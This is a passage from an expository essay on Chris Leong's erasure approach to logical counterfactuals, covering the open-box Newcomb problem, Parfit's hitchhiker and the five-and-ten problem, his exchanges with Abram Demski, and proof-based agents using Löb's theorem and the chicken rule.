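The main attraction of the erasure approach is that every world it compares could have existed. Leong also applies this requirement to the problem itself, suggesting that if no erasure yields perfectly consistent alternatives, there was no decision problem to begin with. He thinks the approach also resolves the five-and-ten problem, a puzzle about agents that reason badly when they suppose an act they will not perform.

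His first guess is that the erasure approach applies to the problems for which Yudkowsky and Soares designed functional decision theory, where the reward depends only on what the agent does or what someone predicts it will do. These include the open-box problem, but not a game that rewards agents for choosing in alphabetical order.

Leong thinks the class of fair problems could be slightly wider. Suppose the reward depends on whether a program outputs A or B and also on whether it runs for a short or a long time. Suppose too that the program can work out the reward for each of the four combinations and still have time to stop early enough to count as short. If a short run has the highest reward, it stops at once, and if a long run does, it idles before giving its output. Such a program can get the highest reward whichever combination offers it, so Leong would call the problem fair in a limited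 sense, even though the reward depends on something besides the output. A program that has to handle many different problems, or that double-checks its arithmetic, might use up the time it needed for a short run. If the initial calculation alone takes too long, the program can still win if a long run is best.

Leong does not specify how to choose which facts to erase in a new problem. He describes his exploration as "mainly informal" and leaves to future work the questions of when erasure is possible and how to do it in general. In the comments on *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, he says that he has not spent much time on how to determine what to forget. He would be pleased even with a method that people could apply only by hand, case by case, if it accounted for most existing intuitions about these problems, because it would expose the hidden assumptions to criticism. He also calls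 the approach his idiosyncratic take and says he doesn't know whether he has convinced anyone else.

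## Why erasure struggles with the open box

In January 2019 Leong called it natural to erase the fact that the agent sees the million. By 28 November he was less comfortable with this step, writing in *Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing* that it had always felt "kind of shaky". He still mostly agreed with his old argument but thought it too sparse, and he tried to work out why this piece of information should be erased rather than another.

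He first changes the question. A perfect predictor and a visible million leave the agent only one act, so he asks whether the agent made the best choice, and no longer which choice it should make. (He had left this sentence out by accident, and restored it when a reader complained that such an agent has no choice at all.) But "best" still implies a comparison, so we need to imagine a two-boxer. Leong observes that three assumptions cannot all be true of one:

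1. The agent sees $1,000,000 in the large box.
2. The money is there only if the predictor predicted that the agent would one-box on seeing it.
3. The predictor is perfect.

For short, these are the sight of the money, the fill rule and the predictor's accuracy. Leong gives up the first. He doesn't work out what follows from giving up either of the others, but his assumptions are enough to derive it.

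### Three ways to make room for a two-boxer

Dropping the sight of the money gives Leong's comparison from January, with $1,000,000 for the one-boxer and $1,000 for the two-boxer.

Suppose we drop the fill rule instead. The agent sees the million even though the predictor correctly foresaw that the agent would take both boxes. Perhaps this predictor fills the box for everybody. The two-boxer leaves with $1,001,000, and a one-boxer would have left with $1,000,000.

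If we drop the assumption that the predictor is accurate, the box is full because the predictor wrongly expected one-boxing, and the payoffs are the same as when we drop the fill rule.

| Assumption dropped | One-boxing yields | Two-boxing yields | Better act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sight of the money | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | One-box, by $999,000 |
| Fill rule | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | Two-box, by $1,000 |
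| Predictor's accuracy | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | Two-box, by $1,000 |

Leong's main argument against causal decision theory doesn't help us choose a row. He objected in January that a world where the agent gets $1,001,000 is inconsistent. It is inconsistent with the full description of the problem, but so is a world where the two-boxer finds an empty box, because the description includes a visible million. If the predictor is fallible, it could have misjudged a lifelong two-boxer. That world is consistent throughout, including its past, so it is a raw counterfactual by Leong's definition.

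Erasing as little as possible doesn't help either, since each row drops only one assumption. We also can't decide by counting rows. Two of the three favour two-boxing, but only because Leong listed the fill rule and the predictor's accuracy as separate assumptions. Together they imply that the box is full only if the agent would one-box on seeing it full. If we write that as one assumption, one row favours two-boxing and one favours one-boxing.

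The row Leong prefers is awkward by the method's own standards. It is the only row that brings back the rebel, who one-boxes when the box is empty, so it is the only row where the value of one-boxing depends on how the agent would respond to a full box.

One-boxing yields $1,000,000 in every row, which is what the agent in the story receives. The rows differ only in the payoff for two-boxing, which the agent doesn't do, so nothing that happens in the room could show which row is right.

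The method therefore needs a criterion for what to erase, and the criterion will decide the answer. We might keep the general rules of the problem and give up particular facts, which erases the observation of the money and favours one-boxing. Or we might keep what the agent sees and give up something it was only told, which erases the fill rule or the predictor's accuracy and favours two-boxing. But one-boxers will find the first criterion natural and two-boxers the second, so neither criterion gives the other side a reason to change their mind.

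### Weakening the assumption

In November Leong keeps the observation of the money but weakens it from "the agent sees a full box" to "the agent sees a full box or the predictor simulates it seeing one". A two-boxer can satisfy the weaker statement even though it never sees a full box. The predictor simulates its response to one, finds that it would take both boxes, and leaves the large box empty. The comparison is again between $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing. Leong treats the simulation as distinct from the agent and thinks people who say the agent could be the simulation are confused.

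He claims that one advantage of the "or" is that it makes it easier to argue that we are still discussing the same problem. He doesn't say much about why, but presumably it is because every agent in the comparison is still connected to a full box, whereas plain erasure brings in agents who aren't.

Leong concedes that in another sense the change is "essentially the same thing" as erasure. A statement of the form "P or Q" is true whenever Q is true. If the predictor simulates every agent in front of a full box, then "or the predictor simulates it seeing one" is true of every agent. The whole statement then excludes no agents, so keeping it has the same effect as erasing it.

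The revision also works only if the predictor runs simulations. In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, Leong had pointed out that the predictor might work out the agent's choice by high-level reasoning, without simulating it in full. For such a predictor, the clause after "or" is false of every agent, which leaves only the original assumption, under which the agent can only one-box. We can avoid this problem by using "simulates" loosely, to cover any way of working out how the agent would respond to a full box. This seems close to what Leong intends, since he says that a predictor may need to copy only the parts of a mind that bear on the decision.

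Weakening an assumption instead of erasing it doesn't remove the need for a criterion, because we can weaken the other assumptions in the same way. For example, we could assume that the predictor is either perfect or has made one mistake, with this agent, or that the money is there only if the predictor expected one-boxing or was feeling generous. Each of these is weaker than the assumption it replaces, and each allows an agent to see the million, take both boxes and leave with $1,001,000. Weakening may even leave us more to decide, since we can erase an assumption in only one way but weaken it in many.

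Leong accepts part of this. He says the question is no longer "What should I erase?" but "What assumption should I erase or relax?" He also calls thinking about counterfactuals in terms of erasure "incredibly misleading", and says that in this case it made his alternatives harder to justify. He considered renaming the approach, but was reluctant to do so before he better understood what was going on.

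In the November post, an agent facing the empty box can take either one box or two, so there are three worlds to compare, worth $1,000,000, $1,000 and nothing, instead of the January post's two. Leong says it is then trivial to pick the best. That is true, but the fact that a world is best isn't always a reason to do what someone does in it. The best world for a person considering a lottery ticket is one where they buy the ticket and win, but they may still be wise not to buy one. The conclusion still holds here, because any agent who would one-box when facing a full box is sure to find the box full.

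### How wording settles what can vary

Leong says we should give up the sight of the money, rather than the fill rule or the predictor's accuracy, because people who discuss the problem usually understand it that way. In his view, social convention determines what counts as the same problem. He admits that this turns part of the subject into psychological or social analysis, but he thinks that is unavoidable, because if someone could prove what an ambiguous problem meant, it wouldn't be ambiguous. When a commenter offered a short program as a formal version of the problem, Leong replied that someone would still have to justify the claim that the program represents it correctly.

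Two days later, in *Counterfactuals as a matter of Social Convention* (2019), Leong looked at the wording more closely. He compared pairs of sentences that seem to differ in scope. Some seem to describe every alternative, and others may describe only the actual case.

One pair of examples concerns the predictor, often called Omega. "Omega is a perfect predictor" suggests that Omega will be right whatever you choose, so we assume it would be accurate under every alternative. Suppose instead that an infallible source tells you Omega will predict your choice correctly. This is more ambiguous, because it may mean only that Omega is right about the choice you actually make, and leave open whether it would have been right about another.

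Another pair concerns the money. If we're told only that the box in front of you contains $1 million, it isn't clear whether this holds in every alternative. But we may instead be told that the box contains either $0 or $1 million, and that in this case it contains $1 million. The first statement would be unnecessary if it described only the actual case, so we take it to cover the alternatives too, and we take the second to describe what actually happened. Leong thinks describing how "the game works" has a similar effect, since people usually try to win within the rules of a game and don't expect their decision to change the rules.

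In the usual telling, the fill rule is a rule of the game, the predictor is perfect, and the million happens to be there this time. The conventions then all let what the agent sees vary, and one-boxing wins. But the story could instead say that an agent stands in front of a full box, knows the fill rule, and learns from an infallible source that the predictor will be right about its choice. If we read the source's claim as covering only the actual choice, the predictor may be wrong if the agent chooses otherwise, and two-boxing wins by $1,000.

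Part of the difference between those two stories is real. A predictor that would be right whatever the agent did must have a reliable method, while one that will be right on this occasion may just be lucky. An agent has good reason to care which it is facing. But this doesn't settle the dispute, because a causal decision theorist can grant that the method is reliable and still say the forecast is now fixed. If the remaining difference is only in the wording, it is hard to see why it should affect what the agent does. Conventions may tell us what a puzzle's author meant, but someone who met such a predictor in real life would have no wording to consult.

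Leong acknowledges the difficulty, saying that a social element in counterfactuals should seem really puzzling at first, since counterfactuals determine what counts as a good decision, and surely that isn't just a convention. He promises a solution in a later post and for now gives only a hint, linking to a comment in which Abram Demski describes probabilities as somewhere between subjective and objective. The comparison helps up to a point. Two people can assign different probabilities to rain without either making a mistake, but anyone whose probabilities for rain and no rain add up to more than one has made a mistake. For counterfactuals, we would need to know what the corresponding constraints are and whether they rule out any row of the table.

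A reader of the post went further than Leong and denied that the paired sentences differ at all. The reader argued that there is only one world, and that talk of what could have been tempts people to "argue with reality". Leong replied that he largely shared this intuition, but thought we could build a meaningful notion of counterfactuals into our models of the world, even if that notion isn't the only possible one.

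Leong draws two alternative criticisms of erasure from his examples. Erasure may be unnecessary because the problem already implies which information holds in every alternative, so a careful reader can just let the rest vary. Or the problem may be ambiguous about this, and then the real task is to decide how to read it. Together, these criticisms leave erasure little to do, because it can't supply a criterion for what to hold fixed when the problem doesn't.

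A defender of erasure might use the problem's wording as the missing criterion and erase whatever describes only the actual case, but as stated, this rule would erase too much. Leong notes that "The first box contains $1000", without the word "always", could also describe only the actual case. If we erased that too, the first box might contain any amount, and two-boxing would have no definite value.

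### Demski's objections

Demski, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, debated Leong at length in the comments on the January post. They disagreed partly about the problem before anything is erased. Leong had written that when only one act is consistent with a problem, the answer to "What should the agent do?" is that act. Demski replied with the motto that decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent. If an agent would refuse to play its part in a bad outcome, an accurate predictor never brings that outcome about, so the agent benefits from a refusal it never has to carry out.

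Demski applied this to the open boxes. An agent that sees the million has enough information to know that it will one-box. Yet we can still say that causal decision theory would take both boxes there, which is why its followers never see the million. So an act can have consequences even if it is inconsistent with what the agent knows. According to Demski, many academic philosophers assess a theory by its advice to an agent already facing the money, and ignore how that advice affects whether the agent could be there.

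Leong answered that this describes a different test, which rates the agent on whether it can be put in front of a full box at all, not on what it would do there. He also thought that an agent's inability to be in some situation doesn't always count for or against its decision theory, because sometimes whoever formulated the problem is at fault. And he didn't like to rely on a motto when precise reasoning mattered so much.

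### The dinner you would refuse

Demski's best argument is an example he calls a sort of reverse transparent Newcomb. A predictor cooks you dinner, choosing only from meals it predicts you will eat. Demski says you should refuse meals you don't like, even though you know you will eat any meal in front of you.

Suppose the kitchen can make liver or pasta, and that pasta is worth 10 to you, liver 3 and going hungry 0. If you would eat only pasta, the predictor must serve pasta, and you get 10. If you would eat either, the predictor may serve either, and you get 3 or 10. So being someone who refuses liver is never worse and may be much better.

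If a plate of liver arrives, you will eat it, because the predictor serves only what you will eat and is never wrong. Refusing is as impossible as taking both boxes when you see a full one. If we answer "What should you do?" with the only consistent act, we have to advise eating the liver.

In the open-box problem, one-boxing is the only consistent act and also the one Demski recommends, so his disagreement with Leong doesn't change the advice. In the dinner example it does, because Demski recommends the impossible act, whose purpose is to make the situation impossible. The example shows that "do the only thing you can" is bad advice even when you can do nothing else.

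Leong doesn't have to give that advice, because he would erase something before answering. If we erase the plate and keep the predictor's rule and its accuracy, we compare people who would eat liver with people who wouldn't, and refusing comes out ahead. But we could keep the plate and erase the accuracy instead. Then the liver is in front of you whatever you do, and refusing it leaves you hungry, so you should eat, by 3 to 0. As with the boxes, the answer depends on what we erase.

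Demski adds that the example is incomplete until we say what happens if there is nothing you will eat, and suggests that the predictor could then serve nothing. In that case, if liver is the only food in the house, someone who would refuse it gets 0 and someone who would eat it gets 3. So even with the plate erased, it is better to be someone who eats liver, because making an outcome impossible helps only if a better one replaces it.

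Leong responded by narrowing his claim. He now said that these problems are trivial only on their most straightforward interpretation, where the agent's options are the acts consistent with the description. Anyone who wants more options has to interpret the problem differently. Demski lets the agent consider inconsistent acts, while Leong erases information until the acts are consistent.

### Too many free parameters

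Leong objected that Demski's alternative has no criterion for which inconsistent acts to consider. Given a complete description of a universe with an agent in it, every act but one is impossible, and nothing in the description marks some of the impossible acts as real options. Leong granted that he had no criterion for what to erase either, but he preferred this gap because if someone filled it, the problem of logical counterfactuals would be "solved for free".

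Demski didn't think inconsistent acts raised this problem. A decision procedure comes with a list of possible outputs. If the outputs are true and false, the procedure considers both, and nobody has to explain why it doesn't also consider the number 2. Likewise, someone who programs a robot knows what movements it can make, even if the robot can predict which one it will choose. For Demski, the hard part is saying what would follow from an act the agent knows it won't perform. Leong replied that some agents take shortcuts instead of running through a list. He added that an observer can fairly criticise an agent for missing an option it never considered.

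Demski was blunter about the claim that a criterion for forgetting would solve everything, though he warned that he was overstating his position a bit. He said that forgetting has so many free parameters that it hardly reduces the problem. Saying that a criterion for forgetting would give us logical counterfactuals is like saying that logical counterfactuals would give us a decision theory. Both claims may be true, but all the difficulty lies in getting what they assume.

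Leong replied that deontology and virtue ethics also have many free parameters, and that nobody should expect more from such a preliminary proposal. He admitted that "for free" had been a slight exaggeration, because we would still have to justify caring about raw counterfactuals, but he thought this would be much easier than justifying an interest in inconsistent situations. The comparison with ethics is fair as a defence of a young research programme. But erasure alone doesn't tell anyone whether to take the $1,000, just as deontology alone doesn't tell anyone whether to break a particular promise until somebody says which duties there are and how they rank. The table supports Demski, because the method can recommend either act even when the only choice is which assumption to drop.

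Leong would have settled for a criterion that only an outside observer could apply, but Demski thought the agent's need to judge for itself was central to the confusion about decisions. A question elsewhere in the comments raises the same issue for erasure. If a decision theorist has to work out by hand what to forget in each problem, erasure depends on an outside point of view that the agent doesn't have.

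Demski explained his own approach with the five-and-ten problem, where $5 and $10 lie on a table. He imagines a decision theorist who is given a "world with a hole in it" and must design an agent to fill the hole. The agent will know its own source code, and it should take the $10 through reasoning that would also work on other problems. The theorist is free to choose any agent, but whichever agent fills the hole will be in a fully specified universe. Leong starts from the finished universe, with the agent already in it, and asks how anyone could say whether the agent chose well.

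Leong thought his question came first. If we start with tidy textbook problems and go straight to how an agent should reason inside them, we assume some connection between those problems and real agents, and we may be wrong about it. Demski feared the opposite mistake of building a theory on a complete outside view of the world, which decision theorists never have because they are part of the world too. Such a theory might contain assumptions that people would later have to throw out. He ended by saying that they mostly disagreed about what to investigate first, and that Leong should follow whatever most improved his own understanding.

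The open-box problem gives some support to each of them. An observer can at least compare different kinds of agent, which is hard for an agent looking at the million. But the observer has to choose a row of the table before making the comparison, and being outside the room doesn't help with that choice.

### Leong's later position

In *What makes counterfactuals comparable?* (2020), Leong tried an easier question, whether two counterfactuals are fit for comparison. Leong begins with a medical trial. If a researcher gives aspirin to healthy people, gives nothing to a group who mostly have cancer, and finds that the aspirin group is in less pain, we learn little about aspirin. Leong suggests that causal decision theorists have a similar complaint about Newcomb's problem. They think it unfair to compare what the one-boxer and the two-boxer take home, because the one-boxer has a million in the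 box and the two-boxer doesn't.

A commenter named Vojta proposed that two scenarios are comparable if a person's model of the world allows both and both fit what the person has observed. Vojta added that if the model rules one of them out, people often relax the model without saying so. Someone who knows that May has 31 days can still imagine a May with 30, by remembering only that months have between 28 and 31 days, but would object if asked to imagine a May with 370.

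Leong said that this relaxing sounded very similar to the erasure approach, which he had "shifted away from". He had realised that the approach didn't match how people use counterfactuals, because they don't construct them only by erasing information. He was more interested in another of Vojta's suggestions, that we replace what someone observed with a different observation and leave the model alone. This goes beyond erasure because it puts a new fact in place of the old one. In the open-box problem, we would replace the sight of a full box with the sight of an empty one when we imagine the two-boxer, and one-boxing would win by $999,000. But a two-boxer rejects the criterion of changing the observation and keeping the model, and Vojta offers it as a description of what people often take for granted.

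In his reply, Leong compares counterfactuals to numbers. People began with the counting numbers and added fractions, zero and negative numbers because they were convenient. Each addition was a convention, but not an arbitrary one. He thinks counterfactuals similarly make the most straightforward sense when we are really uncertain what will happen, and that we extend the idea from there to cases where we aren't. He expected that several properties make people more or less willing to accept something as a counterfactual, and that we could identify the main ones and let each person decide how much weight to give them. If so, two people could weigh the properties differently and disagree about the open boxes without either being confused.

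Leong later came to think that we can understand counterfactuals only from within counterfactual reasoning, and he offered a $1,000 prize for the best post that engaged with the idea. He rejects David Lewis's view that other possible worlds are as real as ours, so he concludes that counterfactuals are at least partly a human construction. They may be an inescapable part of how people think, in which case we can only describe them while using them. Or they may be a tool that people adopted because it was useful. But to show that a tool is useful, we have to imagine using other tools instead and imagine the circumstances in which we might need them, and both require counterfactual reasoning.

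He doesn't treat this circularity as a reason to give up counterfactuals, but it does affect what we can expect from a criterion for erasure. To defend erasing the sight of the money and not the predictor's accuracy, we would probably argue that agents would do worse if they reasoned the other way. That claim is itself a counterfactual, and a two-boxer would ask what we had held fixed.

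## What a program does on an input it can never receive

A two-boxer facing a perfect predictor never sees a full box, but the predictor must know how the two-boxer would respond to one in order to apply the full-box rule.

Before he proposed erasure, Leong worked on this difficulty in *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors*, using the example of Parfit's hitchhiker. You are stranded in the desert without money. A driver will take you to town only if she predicts that you will pay her once you get there, and she is never wrong. Once you are in town, paying gains you nothing. Leong assigns a loss of 1,000,000 to being left in the desert and a loss of 50 to paying.

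Leong reports a consensus on the forum Less Wrong that you ought to pay. But asking whether someone who never pays is acting rationally in town leads to a contradiction, because the driver would never have taken him there. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction (the principle of explosion), so we can prove both that the non-payer in town keeps his money and that he loses it.

### Why not allow a tiny error rate?

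We can avoid the contradiction by letting the driver make occasional mistakes. Suppose she draws a number from 1 to 10,000, gives everyone a lift if she draws a 1, and otherwise judges perfectly. Even if she draws 120, we can imagine that she drew a 1 and ask what a non-payer would do in town.

Leong objects that agents may reasonably treat a perfect predictor differently from one that errs very rarely. He gives no example, but the evidential agent does this when it sees the full box. Under Yudkowsky and Soares's convention, it takes both boxes at any error rate above zero and one box at exactly zero. So the right answer for a nearly perfect predictor may be wrong for a perfect one.

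The error rate doesn't change how we rank kinds of agent. Someone who never pays loses 999,900 on average with the fallible driver and 1,000,000 with the perfect one, while someone who always pays loses 50 with either. The error rate does matter when we ask what a person already in town should do, because only the fallible driver brings non-payers there.

Leong considers a second repair, in which the driver predicts whether it would be logically coherent for the agent to be in town. She could then count on being paid by any agent who passes this test. But he can't say in concrete terms what would make an agent fail it. A commitment not to pay in an impossible situation hardly seems to be a commitment. Contradictory situations also all seem to be the same, since everything is true in each of them, so it is hard to see how an agent could commit to different acts in different ones.

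### Separating observations from worlds

Leong's solution is to separate what the agent observes from the world that the observations describe. His construction has four parts:

- **World models with holes.** Each model describes the world but leaves out how the agent decides. The hitchhiker problem has three: the desert at the start, the town after the driver has predicted payment, and the desert after she has predicted non-payment.
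- **Observation sequences.** There is at least one for each world model. The sequence for the town consists of the rules of the problem, then the desert, then the town. Leong counts the rules as observations, as if an oracle had told the agent about them.
- **A fact-derivation algorithm, *f*.** It takes a sequence of observations and returns a number that stands for a world model. The town is number 2, for example. Every agent uses the same *f*.
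- **A decision algorithm, *d*.** It takes the number and returns an act. "Always Pay" and "Never Pay" are two such algorithms.

The number keeps the contradiction out of the agent's input. If Never Pay instead took the description of the town as a set of premises, its own behaviour would contradict them, and it could derive anything. The number 2 doesn't contradict anything, so Never Pay can receive it and return "don't pay".

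Let *o* be the observations that lead to the town. They are consistent for Always Pay, so *f*(*o*) picks out a coherent world. Leong defines what Never Pay would do in that world as *d*(*f*(*o*)), where *d* is Never Pay. This is the output of the non-payer's algorithm on observations that only a payer could make. A perfect predictor is one whose forecast always matches this output.

A commitment not to pay in town now means that the agent will refuse to pay if it receives those observations. The agent may work out that it will never receive them, but Leong notes that its model of the world could be mistaken. He concludes that we can meaningfully ask what an agent would do given an impossible input, though not what it would do in an impossible situation.

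More than one sequence of observations may lead to the same world. Leong handles this by adding the details of the observation to the world model, because they may affect the prediction even if they seem irrelevant to the choice. An agent might leave the $1,000 behind when it sees a million in banknotes but take both boxes when it sees a cheque. We can't say what this agent would do "if it saw the million" without specifying whether it sees banknotes or a cheque.

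### The boxes as a program

According to Arbital, the open-box problem is structurally similar to Parfit's hitchhiker, and no known decision theory implies otherwise. In both, a predictor grants a large benefit only to agents who would later give up a small one, and the agent chooses after seeing that it has the large benefit.

| | Parfit's hitchhiker | Open boxes |
|---|---|---|
| What the predictor asks | Would you pay if you were in town? | Would you one-box if you saw a full box? |
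| Result if yes | Reach town and pay: −50 | See the million and take it: $1,000,000 |
| Result if no | Stay in the desert: −1,000,000 | See an empty box: $1,000 or nothing |
| What never happens | Reach town and don't pay: 0 | See the million and take both: $1,001,000 |

An agent in front of an empty box still has a choice, but a hitchhiker left in the desert has none, so the hitchhiker problem has no rebel. People also react differently to the two problems. Leong finds a consensus for paying the driver, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares call two-boxing the most common view of the open boxes. This may be partly because the driver has done you a favour and receives the fare, while nobody benefits from the $1,000 you leave in the small box. But if the only reason for paying is that payers end up in town, the same reasoning supports leaving the $1,000.

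Leong's construction becomes quite short when we apply it to the boxes. Let `agent` be any program that takes "full" or "empty" as its input and returns "one-box" or "two-box":

```
if agent("full") == "one-box":
    box = "full"
else:
    box = "empty"

act = agent(box)
winnings = payoff(act, box)
```

The program calls the agent twice, first to predict its choice and then to get the choice itself. For a two-boxer, the first call has "full" as its input and returns "two-box", so the box is left empty and there is never a full box. The second call has "empty" as its input and also returns "two-box", and the agent wins $1,000.

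The predictor doesn't have to run the first call, because it could work out the result by studying the code. In the same way, we can know without pressing any keys that a calculator would show an even number if we doubled 7,319 on it. `agent("full")` has a value whether or not the predictor runs simulations, so this approach avoids one weakness of Leong's November revision, which works only if the predictor runs them.

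Every program does something when it receives "full", even if it only crashes. A program that crashes hasn't returned "one-box", so the predictor leaves its box empty.

However, the program doesn't settle whether to take both boxes. If we replace the agent with one that returns "two-box" on every input, the new agent wins $1,000. If we run the original one-boxer and only change the variable `act` to "two-box" just before the last line, it wins $1,001,000. A causal decision theorist can accept every line of the code and still say that the second change, rather than the first, represents a choice.

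### A Haskell program and what it proves

Commenters on the November post, *Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing*, discussed whether a program like this is enough. One commenter asked why a two-boxer should be a problem at all, since the predictor can simulate it, show the simulation a full box and see what happens. A later comment offered a small Haskell program to show that two-boxing is a consistent outcome. Under the full-box rule, that can only mean two-boxing when the box is empty.

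Leong called the program "kind of cool" but thought it missed the point. He argued that a valid proof can still have a false conclusion if one of its premises is false, so someone who formalises an informal problem has to justify the translation. The commenter answered that the program was the formalisation, with all its premises visible, and that Leong should be able to identify the one he rejected.

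Leong, who didn't know Haskell, objected to a premise built into the program. In the usual story, you see a full box, rather than either you or a simulation of you seeing one. Leong agreed that we should reinterpret the story, but he wanted to do so explicitly. The commenter replied that the two of them didn't disagree, because Leong was trying to justify an approach that people were already using.

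The program shows that we can treat the full box as an input without contradiction. But two-boxers deny that an agent who is actually looking at a million dollars should care what its code would do in a simulation, and the program can't show that they are wrong.

### When the agent proves theorems about itself

The pseudocode doesn't specify how the agent chooses its output. If the agent compares its options by working out what would follow from each, it has to reason about acts it won't perform, and the contradiction can reappear in its reasoning. Leong later added a note to his post saying that Vladimir Slepnev, who writes as cousin_it, had discussed the problem years earlier and pointed out that inconsistent situations can lead to spurious counterfactuals. Here, a spurious counterfactual is a statement "if I do *a*, I get *x*" that the agent can prove only because it won't do *a*.

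The five-and-ten problem is the simplest example. An agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it wants money. It knows its own source code and can prove theorems about it in formal arithmetic. Suppose that its code contains this rule:

*Take the $5 if arithmetic proves, for some x greater than y, that "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". Otherwise take the $10.*

The agent takes the $5, even though its rule is to take the smaller bill only if there is a proof that doing so pays more. To see why, let *S* be the sentence "If I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0".

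1. Suppose that *S* has a proof. Then the rule makes the agent take the $5, because 5 is greater than 0.
2. The agent gets $5, so the first half of *S* is true.
3. The agent doesn't take the $10, so the second half of *S* is true as well, simply because its "if" part is false.
4. So if *S* has a proof, *S* is true. The agent's theory can follow this argument too, and therefore proves "if *S* is provable, then *S*".
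5. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, states that a theory of this kind which proves "if *S* is provable, then *S*" also proves *S*.

So *S* has a proof, and the agent takes the $5. Everything it has proved is true. It can also prove that it gets $10 if it takes the $10, which is also vacuously true, because it doesn't take the $10. The mistake is to use these "if" statements to predict what would happen.

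In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) call a counterfactual about something logically impossible a "counterpossible". Some counterpossibles seem to make sense. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which roughly means that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. Even if someone proved this, we could still imagine how Internet encryption would fail if P = NP. But formal logic doesn't tell us which counterpossibles to accept, because everything follows from a falsehood.

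Their own proof-based agent instead lists the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome in turn, it goes through its acts, looking for a proof that the act leads to that outcome, and performs the first act for which it finds one. This rule defines a good choice but is not a practical algorithm, because it requires a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether a search for a proof will ever succeed.

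This agent takes the $10. It starts with the best outcome, $10, and might first check whether taking the $5 leads to it. Since the $5 bill is worth only $5, the agent could prove this only by proving that it won't take the $5. But if it found that proof, it would take the $5, and the proof would be wrong. Assuming that arithmetic proves only truths, there is no such proof. The agent then checks the other bill, proves that taking the $10 leads to $10, and takes it.

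The two rules respond to spurious proofs in opposite ways. If a spurious proof makes an act look bad, the agent avoids the act, which is what allows the proof to succeed. If it makes an act look good, the agent performs the act and so refutes the proof. Soares and Fallenstein's agent looks for the best outcome first, so only a spurious proof that makes an act look good could mislead it, and no such proof can exist. They conclude that an agent reasoning about itself in this way gets the best outcome it can prove attainable.

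Their method can fail when an agent uses it to evaluate a program other than itself. They give the example of a program that always outputs Low, where the acts High, Med and Low would be worth 3, 2 and 1. Arithmetic proves that the program doesn't output Med, and therefore also that if the program outputs Med, the result is 3. If the method checks Med before High, it names Med as the program's best option. Such a proof is harmless when the agent evaluates itself, because the agent would act on it and make it false. When the agent evaluates another program, its conclusion about Med doesn't change what that program does.

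Proof search also works only if the agent can prove that an act leads to a definite outcome, which it often can't do when chance is involved. Soares and Fallenstein suggest that the agent might instead calculate the expected value given that it performs the act. But an act that it certainly won't perform has probability zero, so the expected value given that act is undefined, as it is for evidential decision theory with a perfect predictor.

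### Doing what you have proved you won't do

A more direct remedy, often called the chicken rule, has the agent look for proofs about its own choice before it compares anything. If it proves that it won't perform some act, it performs that act at once.

This fixes the agent that took the $5. The agent can prove from the setup that taking the $10 would yield $10. Together with *S*, which gives $0 for the same act, this implies that the agent won't take the $10. So if *S* had a proof, the agent could also prove that it won't take the $10, and the new rule would make it take the $10, so arithmetic would have proved something false. If arithmetic proves only truths, *S* has no proof, and the agent takes the $10 by its original rule. The argument for *S* fails at the first step, because a proof of *S* would no longer make the agent take the $5.

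The agent never carries out the threat in this problem. The threat only stops the agent from proving which bill it will take, although we can work out which one it will take from outside. Both acts are therefore consistent with everything the agent can prove, so it doesn't have to forget anything. *Clarifying Logical Counterfactuals* allows for this exception, saying that complete knowledge of the agent and its environment leaves only one act "unless you run into issues with unprovability".

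Suppose that the agent in the open-box problem treats everything in the story as an axiom, including that it sees the million. It can then prove in a few steps that it will one-box and therefore won't two-box, so the chicken rule makes it two-box. Soares and Fallenstein's rule also makes it two-box, because the agent can prove that two-boxing leads to $1,001,000, the best outcome on the list. Either way, `agent("full")` returns "two-box", so the predictor leaves the box empty.

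These agents reasoned validly, but their axiom that the box is full is false when the predictor tests them. An agent could avoid this by asking which response to the input "full" pays best, without assuming that the box is full. That comes close to choosing among whole input-output maps, and Leong acknowledges that updateless decision theory already used something very similar to his construction.

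### Forgetting instead of proving

Leong thinks erasure also deals with the five-and-ten problem. Once the agent forgets what it knows about its own decision, two consistent worlds remain. In one it takes the $5 and has $5, and in the other it takes the $10 and has $10. It compares them and takes the $10.

This works only if the agent forgets enough. An agent that erases the conclusion "I will take the $5" but still knows its own code can prove the conclusion again, so it must also set aside the part of the code that determines its choice. In the open-box problem, it must do this while remembering that the predictor's forecast matches whatever that code returns. If it forgot the match too, the contents of the box would be unrelated to its choice.

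One advantage of erasure over the chicken rule is that an outside observer can use it. An observer evaluating the program that always outputs Low can't threaten to make it output Med, but can ignore the fact that it always outputs Low and compare the three options. That removes the spurious proof about Med. This counts in Leong's favour, because he wanted a method that an observer could apply. But with erasure someone still has to decide how much of the code to forget, whereas the chicken rule specifies exactly what the agent should do.

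### What can't be handed over as an input

A full box is easy to turn into an input because it is outside the agent. The predictor can show the agent a picture of a full box or pass it the word "full". Creating an input is harder when the impossible thing is a conclusion the agent reaches by its own reasoning.

Leong suggests extending his method to questions like "What if the 1000th digit of pi were even?" Suppose the digit is odd. We can tell the agent that it is even and see how the agent responds. But if the agent can calculate the digit, it may discover that we told it something false, and we would then learn how it responds to a false report about pi. Leong grants that his approach avoids the contradiction here but offers few hints for solving such problems in general.

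In the five-and-ten problem, the agent sees both bills whichever one it takes, so neither choice requires an impossible input. But given this input, this particular program can take only the bill it does take. We could give it a note reading "You will take the $5", but an agent that knows its own code would treat the note as a claim to check. To find out what it would do after proving the claim for itself, we would have to alter its reasoning, and would then be studying a different program.

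This isn't a problem for a predictor that runs the agent's whole program in front of a simulated full box. The run includes all of the agent's reasoning, even any inference that it is bound to one-box, and the predictor needs only the final output. It is a problem for someone who wants to know whether that output was the best one. Each agent's `agent("full")` has a single value. If that value is "one-box", asking what the agent would have won by two-boxing means supposing that the same code returned something else on the same input, and no choice of input makes that possible.

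## Treating yourself as possibly the predictor's simulation

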